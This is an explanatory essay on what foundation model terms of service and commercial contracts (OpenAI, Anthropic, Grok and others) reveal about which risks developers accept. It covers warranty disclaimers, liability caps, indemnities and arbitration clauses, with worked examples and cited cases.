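# What foundation model terms of service reveal about which risks developers accept

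## The contracts, their clauses and what they can show

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on very broad data and usable for many different tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models. A developer is a company that trains such a model and offers it to others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer is a business that builds a product on a developer's model. An end user is the person who types the questions, in either the developer's own app or a deployer's product. Output is whatever the model returns, from an essay to an online purchase.

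The contracts between these parties set out what customers may do with a model, what the developer promises about it, and who pays when something goes wrong. They are one of the few places where a developer takes a position on its own risks with money at stake, since a promise to cover a customer's legal bills can turn out to be expensive and a refusal to promise anything can lose the developer sales. But they are hard to use as evidence of what developers believe, because a company can refuse a risk for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it thinks its product is.

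### Which documents, and who agrees to them

Using ChatGPT counts as accepting OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026. Using Claude likewise counts as accepting Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on October 8, 2025.

Organisations get a different contract. A company that wants Claude for its staff, or wants to build a product on it, accepts Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, gives their effective date as June 17, 2025. OpenAI's equivalent is its Services Agreement, which a customer accepts by clicking "I agree" or accepting an order form. OpenAI replaced the version of May 1, 2025 with one effective January 1, 2026.

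A deployer's users agree to the deployer's terms and usually have no contract with the developer for that product, so the developer can reach them only through the deployer. Anthropic, for instance, requires its business customers to warn their users that factual statements in output need to be checked independently.

Each of these contracts consists of several documents. The main terms incorporate by reference a separate usage policy, which lists forbidden and conditional uses. OpenAI (2025) incorporates an addendum on personal data into its business agreement in the same way. Service-specific terms add rules for single products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, 2026, override the main agreement wherever the two conflict, so anyone who reads only the main agreement can be wrong about what the contract says.

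Big customers often negotiate their own terms, most of which stay private. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) surveyed the published terms of 86 products but left out four enterprise products, including IBM Watson, because their sellers rely heavily on private documents. A government version of OpenAI's services agreement is public. The General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, approved it on April 30, 2026.

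Open-weight licences differ from these other contracts. The developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone may download them and run the model on their own machines under the licence's conditions. The developer cannot see what downloaders do or cut off their access, so it relies mostly on the licence to control how they use the model.

### The clauses

| Clause | What it means | Example |
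|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | A list of forbidden and conditional uses that forms part of the contract | Anthropic may suspend a business if the business or its users break the policy |
| Warranty disclaimer | The developer supplies the service without promises of accuracy, quality or fitness for a purpose | OpenAI supplies ChatGPT "as is" |
| Liability cap | The most that one party can owe the other | Anthropic owes a business at most the fees it paid in the previous 12 months |
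| Exclusion of consequential damages | Neither party pays for losses that follow indirectly from a failure | A shop whose Claude-based assistant breaks down cannot recover its lost profits |
| Indemnity from developer to customer | The developer pays the customer's legal costs and damages when a third party brings a certain kind of claim | Anthropic defends a paying business against a claim that output infringed a copyright |
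| Indemnity from customer to developer | The same promise in the other direction | The business defends Anthropic when someone sues over a use that broke the usage policy |
| Arbitration clause | The parties take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court | OpenAI lets ChatGPT users opt out within 30 days of opening an account |
| Right to change the terms | The developer may rewrite the contract without the customer's signature | Anthropic's changes generally take effect 30 days after it posts them |

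How these clauses interact matters more than any of them alone, because together they can leave Anthropic owing very different amounts for losses of the same size, caused by the same model under the same contract. Suppose a business has paid Anthropic $50,000 over the past year, and Claude writes faulty code that costs $2 million to repair. The business can recover at most $50,000, and probably nothing, because Anthropic never promised that output would be free of errors. If instead a photographer sues the business over an image-describing feature whose output copied her captions, and wins $2 million, Anthropic owes the whole judgment, because its cap does not apply to its indemnities. The exception is a claim that falls under an exclusion, such as the one for output the customer has altered.

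### People who never agreed

These terms bind only the parties who accepted the contract. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), a grill operator had signed a job application that required him to arbitrate any dispute with his employer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, later sued the employer over its treatment of him. The employer argued that his agreement limited what the agency could win for him in court. The Court disagreed because the agency had not signed the agreement, and "a contract cannot bind a nonparty."

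For AI developers, the nonparty may be someone a user has hurt. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued Microsoft, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint describes the case as the first against an AI company over harm to a third party, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). In November 2026 James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to murder him, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). Any liability cap or arbitration clause in the terms does not apply to these claims merely because the son or the wife accepted it.

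OpenAI has to meet such cases with other arguments. It has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University on the grounds that it could not have known the shooter's plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Both arguments belong to tort law, the law of civil wrongs between people who need have no contract. (Courts do make exceptions to the nonparty rule, for example when someone brings a claim that belonged to the person who signed, so the position is murkier when a family sues over the death of the user.)

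A developer cannot stop outsiders from suing it, but an indemnity clause can require its customer to pay. These clauses vary in scope. Suppose a clinic builds a chatbot and a patient who followed the chatbot's advice sues the developer. Under OpenAI's agreement of May 2025, the clinic must cover any claim related to its application. Anthropic's customers must cover only claims related to the data they supplied or to uses that broke the rules. If the patient's claim concerns neither, Anthropic pays for its own defence, and no cap limits what the patient can win.

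### Why a developer might refuse a risk

If a developer declines to promise that output is accurate, the natural inference is that it expects a lot of errors. Economists have formalized this inference. Michael Spence, in a 1977 article on product failure and producer liability, and Sanford Grossman, in a 1981 article on the informational role of warranties, treated a warranty as a signal of quality. Suppose a failure costs a customer $1,000, and one developer's model fails one customer in a hundred while a rival's fails one in ten. A full warranty costs the reliable developer $10 per customer and the rival $100. The reliable developer can afford to offer one, and buyers who understand this will take the lack of a warranty from the rival as a sign that its model is worse. Grossman argued that once the best sellers offer warranties, the next best have a reason to do so too, and so on until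 only the worst offer none.

The argument depends on buyers noticing the terms, but Newman and Sawicki cite a study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to them. It also depends on failures that a court can verify and that the buyer did not cause, and both conditions are hard to meet in a chatbot conversation.

A developer might also believe that a harm is very unlikely but refuse to accept the risk because it could not pay for the damage. A one-in-a-million chance of a $100 billion loss has the same expected cost, $100,000, as a hundred routine claims of $1,000 each. Companies can treat the routine claims as a business expense, but the single large loss would bankrupt most of them. Model failures may also happen together, because a flaw in a model reaches every deployer that uses it on the same day, whereas refrigerators mostly break down one at a time.

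Another possibility is that the customer can prevent the harm more cheaply than the developer. The idea comes from accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the party who could most cheaply have avoided it, now usually called the least-cost avoider. Two years later, he and Jon Hirschoff proposed asking which party is better placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of preventing them, and to act on the answer. George Priest applied similar reasoning to consumer warranties in 1981. He argued that a manufacturer covers the defects it can prevent or insure against more cheaply than the buyer can, and excludes the rest.

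Some AI clauses fit very well with the principle that a risk should fall on the party better able to avoid it. OpenAI promises to cover copyright claims over output, but not if the customer turned off the filters OpenAI supplied, which only the customer can do. Other clauses fit the principle badly. Of the 72 products in Newman and Sawicki's survey whose terms require promises from users, half require a promise not to infringe anyone's rights. Newman and Sawicki object that output is partly random, so a user may be unable to foresee an infringement. If they are right, the clause puts the cost of infringement on the party less able to avoid it.

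Bargaining power also affects which risks a developer accepts. A developer that writes the contract alone, for millions of people who will accept it without reading it, can refuse any risk it likes, including risks it could easily bear.

Finally, an AI company's disclaimer may not reflect any judgment about AI, because lawyers drafting terms for a new product start from the terms of an old one. Newman and Sawicki found that most warranty disclaimers in their sample include the "as is" wording that the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for American sales law much older than generative AI, gives as an example. They also found that the terms of Janitor AI, a chatbot company, appear to send disputes to the courts of "Netherlands County", California. California has no such county, so the company probably didn't think carefully about the clause.

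### Telling the explanations apart

A single clause is usually compatible with several of these explanations, so the useful evidence lies in comparisons.

The clearest comparisons are between clauses in the same contract, because the customer and its bargaining power stay the same. OpenAI covers business customers against copyright claims over most output from its API, but excludes Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Someone had to write that exception for that product, so it was not copied from another contract. This leaves three explanations, and the contract does not show which is correct: OpenAI thinks claims over voices are likely, thinks they would be costly, or thinks customers should prevent them (it forbids customers to reproduce a person's voice without consent).

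Comparing customer tiers instead holds the technology roughly constant and varies the customer. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI warrants to businesses that its services will match their documentation, a promise that ChatGPT's individual users do not get. The US government got even better terms in the version approved in April 2026. OpenAI gave up the customer's indemnity, arbitration and the right to suspend service over a breach of its policies, and it lifted the liability cap for injury or death caused by negligence. Bargaining power explains some of these differences, which cannot mean that the model is safer in a government office. Federal law explains others, since it generally bars agencies from promising open-ended indemnities. The sentence lifting the cap probably came from a standard federal form, because it refers to the "licensor's" negligence where the rest of the agreement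 would use OpenAI's name.

What the government did not get is also informative. The service is still "as is", and OpenAI still declines to guarantee that output is accurate. It is possible that the government never asked. But a refusal that survives a customer of that size is harder to put down to power alone. (The public business version is a year older than the government one, so a few of the differences may reflect the date.)

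A third comparison is between versions of the same terms over time. Some older versions are still available, such as Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), which remain online as an archived text. If a developer disclaims accuracy because errors are common, the disclaimer should soften as models improve, but if the developer fears a rare catastrophe, better average performance should change little. A clause that appears alongside a new product or soon after a lawsuit probably reflects somebody's judgment about that risk. Many edits don't reflect any such judgment. For example, the change that ConductAtlas logged in OpenAI's business terms on May 26, 2026 was the removal of two words and a vertical bar from the page header.

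The most direct way to test the copying explanation is to compare AI contracts with ordinary online ones. Where the two match, copying is the simplest explanation, but they don't always match. Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in 54.7% of the AI terms they studied, compared with 66% in an earlier survey of online terms across other industries. Even an exact match is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because a developer that copied its disclaimer in the first year and has since rewritten the clauses around it has had several chances to promise more.

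## ChatGPT's consumer terms: what an individual user accepts

Individuals in the United States who use ChatGPT, free or by subscription, accept OpenAI's Terms of Use dated January 1, 2026. OpenAI still had that version on its website in late July 2026 and appears not to have replaced it since. It uses the same text in most of the world outside Europe. The contract also includes OpenAI's service-specific terms from November, which are newer than the main document. Users can be as young as 13 if a parent agrees.

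### What OpenAI promises about the answers

OpenAI does not promise that ChatGPT's answers are right. Its "as is" clause excludes even the warranties that American law would otherwise add to a contract. One of these is the warranty of merchantability, an unwritten promise that goods will do what such goods ordinarily do. A kettle that never boils breaches this warranty even if the seller never said it would boil. It is debatable whether a chatbot counts as "goods", but OpenAI seldom has to argue the point because of the disclaimer.

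OpenAI warns that output may not accurately reflect real people, places or facts because of the "probabilistic nature of machine learning". A language model builds an answer by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text, so it can produce a sentence that is likely but false.

OpenAI also requires users to evaluate output for accuracy before they use or share it, with human review where appropriate. Users agree not to treat output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice, and they accept that any use of it is at their "sole risk". They may not use output about a person to make important decisions about them, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan.

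If a user claimed that OpenAI broke a promise, OpenAI could cite the disclaimer. It could also cite the duty to check answers and argue that the user broke the contract by acting on one she hadn't verified. OpenAI could use the "sole risk" wording against a claim of negligence (careless conduct that injures someone), because a person who knowingly accepts a risk can lose the right to sue over it.

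OpenAI also makes users responsible for ensuring that the output breaks no law, and gives them whatever rights it has in that output. As far as OpenAI is concerned, a student who publishes a story written by ChatGPT owns it. She has to make sure that it doesn't infringe anyone's copyright, although she can't see which stories OpenAI used to train the model. Another user may receive a similar story and own that one.

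### The most a user could recover

OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the 12 months before the liability arose, whichever is greater. A free user could therefore recover at most $100, while someone who paid $20 a month for the full year could recover up to $240. The cap applies to all of a user's claims combined.

These are maximums, and most users with a complaint about a wrong answer would get less. Suppose a subscriber ruins a $900 espresso machine by following ChatGPT's instructions for descaling it. The cap is $240, but under the contract she will probably recover nothing, because OpenAI never promised correct instructions and she had agreed to check them. If she runs a coffee cart and also loses a week of sales, another clause excludes her lost profits.

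Suppose instead that OpenAI keeps charging her $20 a month for three months after she cancelled. The terms let subscribers cancel at any time, so OpenAI has broken a promise it did make, and she can claim the whole $60. Claims that survive the disclaimer tend to be about billing or refunds, like this one, and they usually fit under the cap. The cap therefore matters most if a court refuses to apply the disclaimer. Even then, the most OpenAI would owe under the contract is roughly a year of the subscriber's fees.

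OpenAI's liability cap may have a gap. It covers liability "under these Terms" and doesn't mention negligence, whereas Anthropic's cap for Claude does. A lawyer for an injured ChatGPT user could argue that a negligence claim arises from general law, not under the terms, and a court would have to decide whether the cap still applies.

### How a dispute proceeds

A user with a complaint must first send it to OpenAI through an online form, and the two sides have 60 days to settle it informally. After that, either side can start arbitration with National Arbitration and Mediation, a private company. A single arbitrator, either a retired judge or a lawyer licensed in California, hears the case, usually by video. OpenAI promises not to seek its legal costs unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. Users can also go to small claims court, a sensible choice for someone with at most $240 at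 stake.

The arbitration clause also lets either party ask a court to stop infringement of intellectual property or misuse of the service. OpenAI is more likely to need this exception, since a user who wants money generally has to use arbitration or small claims court.

A user has 30 days to opt out of arbitration by filling in a form. She gets another 30 days whenever OpenAI changes its arbitration terms, but if she rejects a change, she stays bound by the last version she accepted. Almost nobody opens online terms, so few people are likely to learn about the form in time.

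The contract also includes a class waiver, a promise to bring claims only as an individual. For small losses, this may matter more than arbitration. If a fault overcharged a million subscribers by $15 each, the combined $15 million loss would be enough to interest a law firm, but hardly any subscribers would pursue $15 alone. OpenAI offers the opt-out only for arbitration and puts the class waiver in a separate paragraph, together with a waiver of jury trial. Read literally, the terms let a user who opts out go to court, but not join a class action or ask for a jury.

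Lawyers have got around class waivers by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, which leaves the company facing fees on each one. Under OpenAI's terms, when the same lawyers file 25 or more similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. A thousand claims would then produce 20 sets of fees instead of a thousand. If part of the arbitration terms is invalid in a way that would allow class proceedings, the whole dispute section no longer applies. OpenAI apparently prefers an ordinary court to a class arbitration, where a company that loses a huge case has very limited rights of appeal.

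These terms don't prevent users from filing lawsuits. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about who reads their conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI has to ask the court to enforce the waiver, and users can argue that it is invalid.

### The European version

People who live in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the UK get a better contract. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI commits to provide ChatGPT "with reasonable skill and care". This commitment took effect on February 15, 2024, according to *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy Updates*, OpenAI's notice to European users. Consumers can sue in their local courts under their own country's law, and the consumer part of the contract has no "as is"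 clause, liability cap, arbitration requirement or class action waiver.

European users still agree that output may be wrong and that they must check it, but OpenAI limits its own liability to them much less. If it has acted with professional diligence, it is responsible for a loss it causes only if the loss came from a breach of the terms or was reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted them. This could help the owner of the espresso machine if she lived in Munich. OpenAI would have trouble calling a loss from a wrong answer unforeseeable, because it warns every user that answers can be wrong, though it would reply that she had agreed to check them.

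These better terms apply only to consumers. A freelance translator in Lyon who uses ChatGPT for work comes under an addendum for business use, which restores the $100 or 12-month cap, Californian law and the San Francisco courts. The terms also differ slightly within Europe. Consumers in the EEA have a legal guarantee covering the service and can withdraw from the contract within 14 days of accepting it. UK residents contract with the American company instead of its Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI tells them they may be able to sue for breach of contract if it violates the terms by acting against their content or account.

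The difference between the US and European terms is evidence about why OpenAI refuses these risks in the United States. A wrong answer is as likely in Munich as in Seattle, so the danger of the product can't explain why only the Seattle user faces a liability cap. Consumer law is the obvious explanation. A 1993 EU directive on unfair terms, for example, lets courts strike out standard clauses that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance against the consumer, and its list of suspect clauses includes some compulsory arbitration clauses. OpenAI evidently can accept broader liability to consumers where the law pushes it to, but it doesn't promise accurate answers in either place.

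### Claude, Grok and the other chatbots

Anthropic's October 2025 US terms for Claude are harsher than OpenAI's in some ways and milder in others. They cap Anthropic's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so a $20-a-month subscriber could recover at most $120. They also exclude both direct and indirect damages. Read literally, that exclusion leaves nothing to recover, so the cap matters only if a court rejects the exclusion.

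Individual Claude users must also indemnify Anthropic, which OpenAI requires only of businesses and organizations. If a user publishes an article written by Claude and the person it describes sues Anthropic for defamation, the user has agreed to pay for Anthropic's lawyers and any damages. Anthropic's terms cap what it owes the user but not what the user owes Anthropic.

On the other hand, Anthropic's terms contain no arbitration clause and no class waiver. Disputes go to the state or federal courts in San Francisco. Claude subscribers have sued Anthropic before a federal judge in California over the amount of usage that its expensive plans include, and Anthropic has asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*, the company argues that the subscribers ignore what its promises actually state. Keeping promises few and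 vague can thus protect a developer against complaints about the service itself, quite apart from wrong answers. (Europeans have a separate contract for Claude, with Anthropic's Irish company.)

Elon Musk folded xAI, Grok's developer, into SpaceX in February 2026 and rebranded it as SpaceXAI in July (KQED, 2026). By late October it was calling itself SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) require individuals to indemnify the company and waive class actions. Disputes go to a court in one of two Texas counties, or to arbitration if that choice of court proves unenforceable. Users also accept sole responsibility for "appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring", a phrase that may have come from a business contract, since it would suit a company installing software much better than a 15-year-old using Grok for homework.

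The best comparison with four other chatbots uses slightly older terms, found online on November 6, 2025. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) studied six services as an EU consumer would meet them. Besides ChatGPT and Claude, it covered Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Le Chat from the French developer Mistral, and the Chinese service DeepSeek. None of the six assured users, paying or not, of accuracy, performance or stability. All six allowed the developer to change the service without notice.

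| Service | Date of terms | Assurance of accuracy | What else an individual accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, US | January 2026 | None | Arbitration unless the user opts out; class waiver; cap of 12 months' fees or $100 |
| ChatGPT, Europe | Undated | None | A duty to check output; no cap or arbitration for consumers |
| Claude, US | October 2025 | None | Indemnity to Anthropic; San Francisco courts; cap of six months' fees or $100 |
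| Grok | October 2026 | None | Indemnity to SpaceXSI; Texas courts; class waiver |
| Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat, DeepSeek | November 2025 | None | Responsibility for output; changes to the service without notice |

To produce these findings, Pandit and colleagues wrote a codebook of 59 questions, such as whether the terms describe the quality of the service and who is liable for output. Four annotators reviewed 21 documents in pairs, with a different pair for each service, and the members of each pair answered the questions separately. In 86 cases, roughly a quarter of all the questions across the six services, the two annotators disagreed or only one of them found an answer. A colleague experienced with legal terms then settled each case with the pair. Copilot's terms accounted for 24 of the disagreements and Le Chat's for only two. An ordinary user is unlikely to work out what a contract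 contains if researchers with a codebook disagree about it this often.

The study is limited to six services at one moment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI have all shown that terms or even company names can change quickly. It also records whether a clause is present, not whether it is valid, which matters a great deal in the EU. Its entry for ChatGPT is puzzling because it lists a warranty disclaimer and no assurance of quality, even though OpenAI's European terms had by then included a promise of reasonable skill and care for more than a year. Perhaps Pandit and colleagues counted the warnings about accuracy as a disclaimer and did not count a promise of care as an assurance of quality. Both choices are defensible, but they make the European contract look more like the American one than it is.

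### How common these clauses are

The survey by Newman and Sawicki covers many more products. They combined a venture-capital firm's list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites with a law firm's list of products that interested its clients, then cut the resulting 101 products to 86, for instance by dropping cloud infrastructure. Research assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025. At least two assistants reviewed each set, and Newman and Sawicki resolved any differences.

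Newman and Sawicki found that 97.7% of the terms exclude warranties and 84.9% purport to void negligence claims. The terms for 75 of the 86 products require users to indemnify the provider. Only two products' terms indemnify users when output infringes someone's rights, though large developers offer many business customers this protection. OpenAI is relatively lenient by comparison, since it doesn't require individuals to indemnify it.

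The working paper compares its figures on arbitration clauses with an earlier survey of 100 companies, Andrea Boyack's 2025 article *Abuse of Contract*. The gap between 54.7% for the AI products and Boyack's 66% is small for samples of this size, since two random samples from the same population would differ by that much about one time in nine. Elsewhere the working paper gives 51% for the AI products, presumably because it is still a draft. The gap is larger for class waivers, at 47% for the AI products against Boyack's 65%, and harder to attribute to chance. Neither sample was random, though, and AI companies may differ from Boyack's companies in age and size as well as in what they sell.

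Many of the AI products' arbitration clauses exempt intellectual property disputes, an exception that Newman and Sawicki rarely found in other markets. Developers probably added it with AI copyright disputes in mind.

The percentages are better evidence of what the AI industry's contracts look like than of what a typical user has accepted. The terms date from early 2025, before the current versions for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Each product counts once, so ChatGPT has the same weight as an image editor with a tiny fraction of its users. Many of the products come from deployers, which pass on risks from a model they did not train.

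### Whether the terms are unfair

Both research teams think the terms disadvantage users. Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms are imbalanced and probably not in good faith, which are the two criteria in the EU's test for unfair clauses. They mainly object that users must ensure that output meets the developer's rules, even though they have no information about how the model works and no control over it. Users who fail can lose their accounts.

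Newman and Sawicki worry more about the clauses' combined effect. A user with a good claim faces a low liability cap, excluded categories of damages and a distant court or an arbitrator, so she may reasonably decide not to pursue it. They also point to research suggesting that even a void clause can discourage people, because they believe it. OpenAI's terms, for example, limit liability "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law" and add that some of the limits may not apply to a given user, who has to find out which ones do. Newman and Sawicki therefore want legislators to void certain clauses and to consider penalties for companies that combine them.

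The argument for the developers starts with the subscription price. Suppose one subscriber in a thousand loses $10,000 a year because of a wrong answer. Full compensation would cost $10 per subscriber per year, or half a month's fee. But if the rate is one in twenty, it would cost $500, more than twice what a subscriber pays in a year. A developer would have trouble estimating the rate because most users never report what they did with an answer. Free users pay nothing, so subscribers or advertisers would have to fund their compensation.

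People also use the same chatbot for very different things. One subscriber asks for a birthday poem and another asks how to rewire a kitchen, and both pay $20. If that price included a warranty, the first subscriber would help pay for the second's risk. Users can usually tell how much depends on an answer, while the developer often can't, and a warranty would give users less reason to check the answer before acting on it. This is a decent argument for leaving the risk with users, at least where they can check.

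Users often aren't able to check a chatbot's answers, because they ask about things they don't know and checking can take as much expertise as answering. Anthropic warns that output may contain errors even when its detail makes it appear accurate, and tells users to confirm everything independently. Better models don't necessarily solve this, since users have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

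Anthropic also says in its terms that it would not offer Claude without the limits on its liability. Lawyers tend to include such sentences to persuade a judge that the limits were part of the bargain, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic could not afford to drop them. The differences between the contracts are better evidence. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to American individuals without asking for an indemnity and to European consumers without a cap on liability, while Anthropic sells Claude without requiring arbitration or a class waiver. A developer can evidently run a cheap mass-market chatbot while leaving out any one of these clauses, which makes it hard to defend each as necessary. Giving up all of them at once might still be expensive, and European consumers may be cheaper to face in court than American ones.

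By contrast, every developer in the table refuses to guarantee accuracy. The price argument is also strongest here, since a guarantee would expose a developer to losses out of proportion to a $20 fee. Newman and Sawicki's concern about accumulated clauses applies more to those that stop users from enforcing the few promises developers do make, such as the one about billing.

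## Anthropic's commercial terms: what a business building on a model accepts

Businesses that build on Claude get a more balanced contract than individuals do. Under the commercial terms still on Anthropic's website in late November 2026, the liability cap protects both sides, and each side promises to defend the other against certain lawsuits. But the business accepts responsibility for what its users do with the model, and part of that responsibility is uncapped.

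### Checking the output

In section D.3, Anthropic makes customers responsible for deciding, before they use or share output, whether it suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. A travel company that wants Claude to answer questions about visas has to judge for itself whether Claude answers them well enough. Chatbot answers reach users within seconds, so most deployers can only test a sample in advance. Anthropic doesn't specify how large the sample should be or how many errors are too many.

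The deployer must give its users an accuracy warning, but Anthropic doesn't prescribe the wording or placement, so a line of small print under the chat box may be enough. A deployer that omits the warning breaks the contract, and Anthropic could suspend its access.

### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic gives businesses two warranties, neither of which concerns Claude: that it has the authority to enter into the contract, and that doing so doesn't violate its own corporate rules. Anthropic supplies the model and its output "as is" and declines to promise that the output is accurate or complete, or that the service will run without interruption.

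Anthropic used exactly the same disclaimer in its terms of January 2024. Claude has improved a great deal since then, so the frequency of ordinary errors probably doesn't explain the clause. Copying doesn't fully explain it either, since Anthropic has rewritten the clauses on publicity, arbitration and users' conduct since then and could have softened this one. The remaining explanations include fear of a rare but very large loss, and the possibility that customers with enough leverage to get a better promise don't use the public terms.

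The 12-month liability cap in Section L.3 applies to both parties, and the section also bars either from recovering lost profits, revenue, data or goodwill. The limits expressly apply to negligence, so they avoid the possible gap in OpenAI's consumer terms.

The liability cap applies to both sides, but a model failure can ruin a deployer, while most deployers can do Anthropic little harm beyond not paying. The exception is a customer that breaks the terms by using Claude's output to train a competing model. The cap would also limit the damages Anthropic could claim from that customer, though Anthropic could still ask a court to make the customer stop.

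Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic makes no exception to the cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. An arbitrator might add one anyway. Californian law governs the contract for most customers outside Europe, and it voids clauses that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury to others. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to a clause that only limited damages.

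### A $2 million mistake

Suppose a software company pays Anthropic $5,000 a month and uses Claude to read suppliers' price lists for 200 kitchen-fitting firms. One supplier changes the layout of its list, and Claude starts reading the price of half a metre of worktop as the price of a metre. The fitters sign contracts with homeowners at prices below cost and lose $1.5 million. Many then cancel their subscriptions, which costs the software company $500,000. If it also compensates the fitters in full, it loses $2 million in total.

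The most it could recover from Anthropic is 12 times $5,000, or $60,000, which is 3% of the loss. If it had been a customer for only four months, the maximum would be $20,000.

It would probably recover nothing because, as with the business with the faulty code, Anthropic never promised correct output. The company had also agreed to judge for itself whether Claude was suitable. It could sue for negligence, but American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between parties to a contract. Even if it won, the exclusion of lost revenue would remove the $500,000. Anthropic would argue that the $1.5 million is an indirect loss too, because it arises from the company's dealings with other people.

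The company's contract with the fitters determines what it owes them. If it promised accurate prices and set no cap, it owes the full $1.5 million. If it capped its liability at a year's fees, as Anthropic does, and each firm pays $3,000 a year, it owes at most $600,000 and the fitters bear the other $900,000. If it also copied Anthropic's disclaimer, it may owe nothing. The fitters can't pass the loss on, because they have already agreed prices with the homeowners. In a chain of contracts like this, the loss tends to fall on whoever last promised something definite, whether or not they could have prevented it.

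### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Deployers that deal with the public may find it harder to pass losses on. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page of the site, the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

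In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

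The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The warning that Anthropic requires deployers to give might persuade a court that a customer shouldn't have trusted an answer, if the warning is clear, but a company can't rely on that.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot probably didn't use a large language model, since the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to one that did. An airline whose chatbot gave 10,000 travellers the same wrong answer could owe about C$6.5 million. If it had built the chatbot on Claude under the current terms, it would have little hope of recovering any of that from Anthropic.

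### When a user breaks the rules

The deployer's largest exposure comes from section K.2. If someone sues Anthropic because the deployer or one of its users broke the usage policy, the deployer has to pay for Anthropic's defence and any judgment. Section L.3.b exempts both sides' indemnities from the liability cap.

A business that runs a letter-writing app might pay Anthropic $5,000 a month. Suppose one user writes letters that trick retired people out of $3 million, and the victims sue Anthropic for making this possible. If they win, the business owes Anthropic $3 million plus legal costs, which is more than 50 times what it paid in a year. It owes this even if it vetted its users carefully, because the indemnity doesn't depend on fault.

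Anthropic's terms attach financial consequences to its safety rules. A deployer that breaks the policy risks losing access to Claude. Its liability for Anthropic's own losses, such as the cost of investigating, is capped, but its liability has no limit if a third party sues.

The deployer's duties have also become stricter. In January 2024, Anthropic required customers only to use "reasonable efforts" to make their users follow the policy. The current terms drop that phrase and allow customers and users to use Claude only in compliance with the policy. The indemnity already applied regardless of effort in 2024, so a deployer that made reasonable efforts could still owe Anthropic money for a user's misconduct. Under the current wording, that misconduct arguably puts the deployer in breach as well.

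The indemnity applies to breaches of the usage policy, the service-specific terms and the ban on building competing products, but not to breaches of the duty to warn users about accuracy. However, the usage policy sets extra conditions for high-stakes uses, so a deployer that ignores them risks unlimited liability.

The deployer must also cover claims related to its own or its users' inputs, even if nobody broke a rule. The more plausible reading limits this to claims about the inputs themselves, such as a lawsuit by a patient whose records a clinic pasted into Claude. Read literally, the clause could apply to almost any claim, since every answer responds to an input, but an arbitrator might prefer the narrower reading because the literal one would make the reference to the usage policy pointless.

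Under Section K.3, the deployer doesn't have to cover a claim to the extent that it arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of the law or breach of the contract. It's unclear whether ordinary carelessness, such as releasing a model that is easy to trick, counts as a violation of the law. The same exclusions limit Anthropic's promise to cover intellectual property claims against the deployer, and six more apply to that promise alone, including one for output the deployer has modified.

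The party that pays also controls the defence. The owner of the letter-writing app could therefore choose the lawyers in a lawsuit about Claude's safety, although Anthropic could reject a settlement that required it to admit wrongdoing. Anthropic might well prefer to give up the indemnity and run the case itself.

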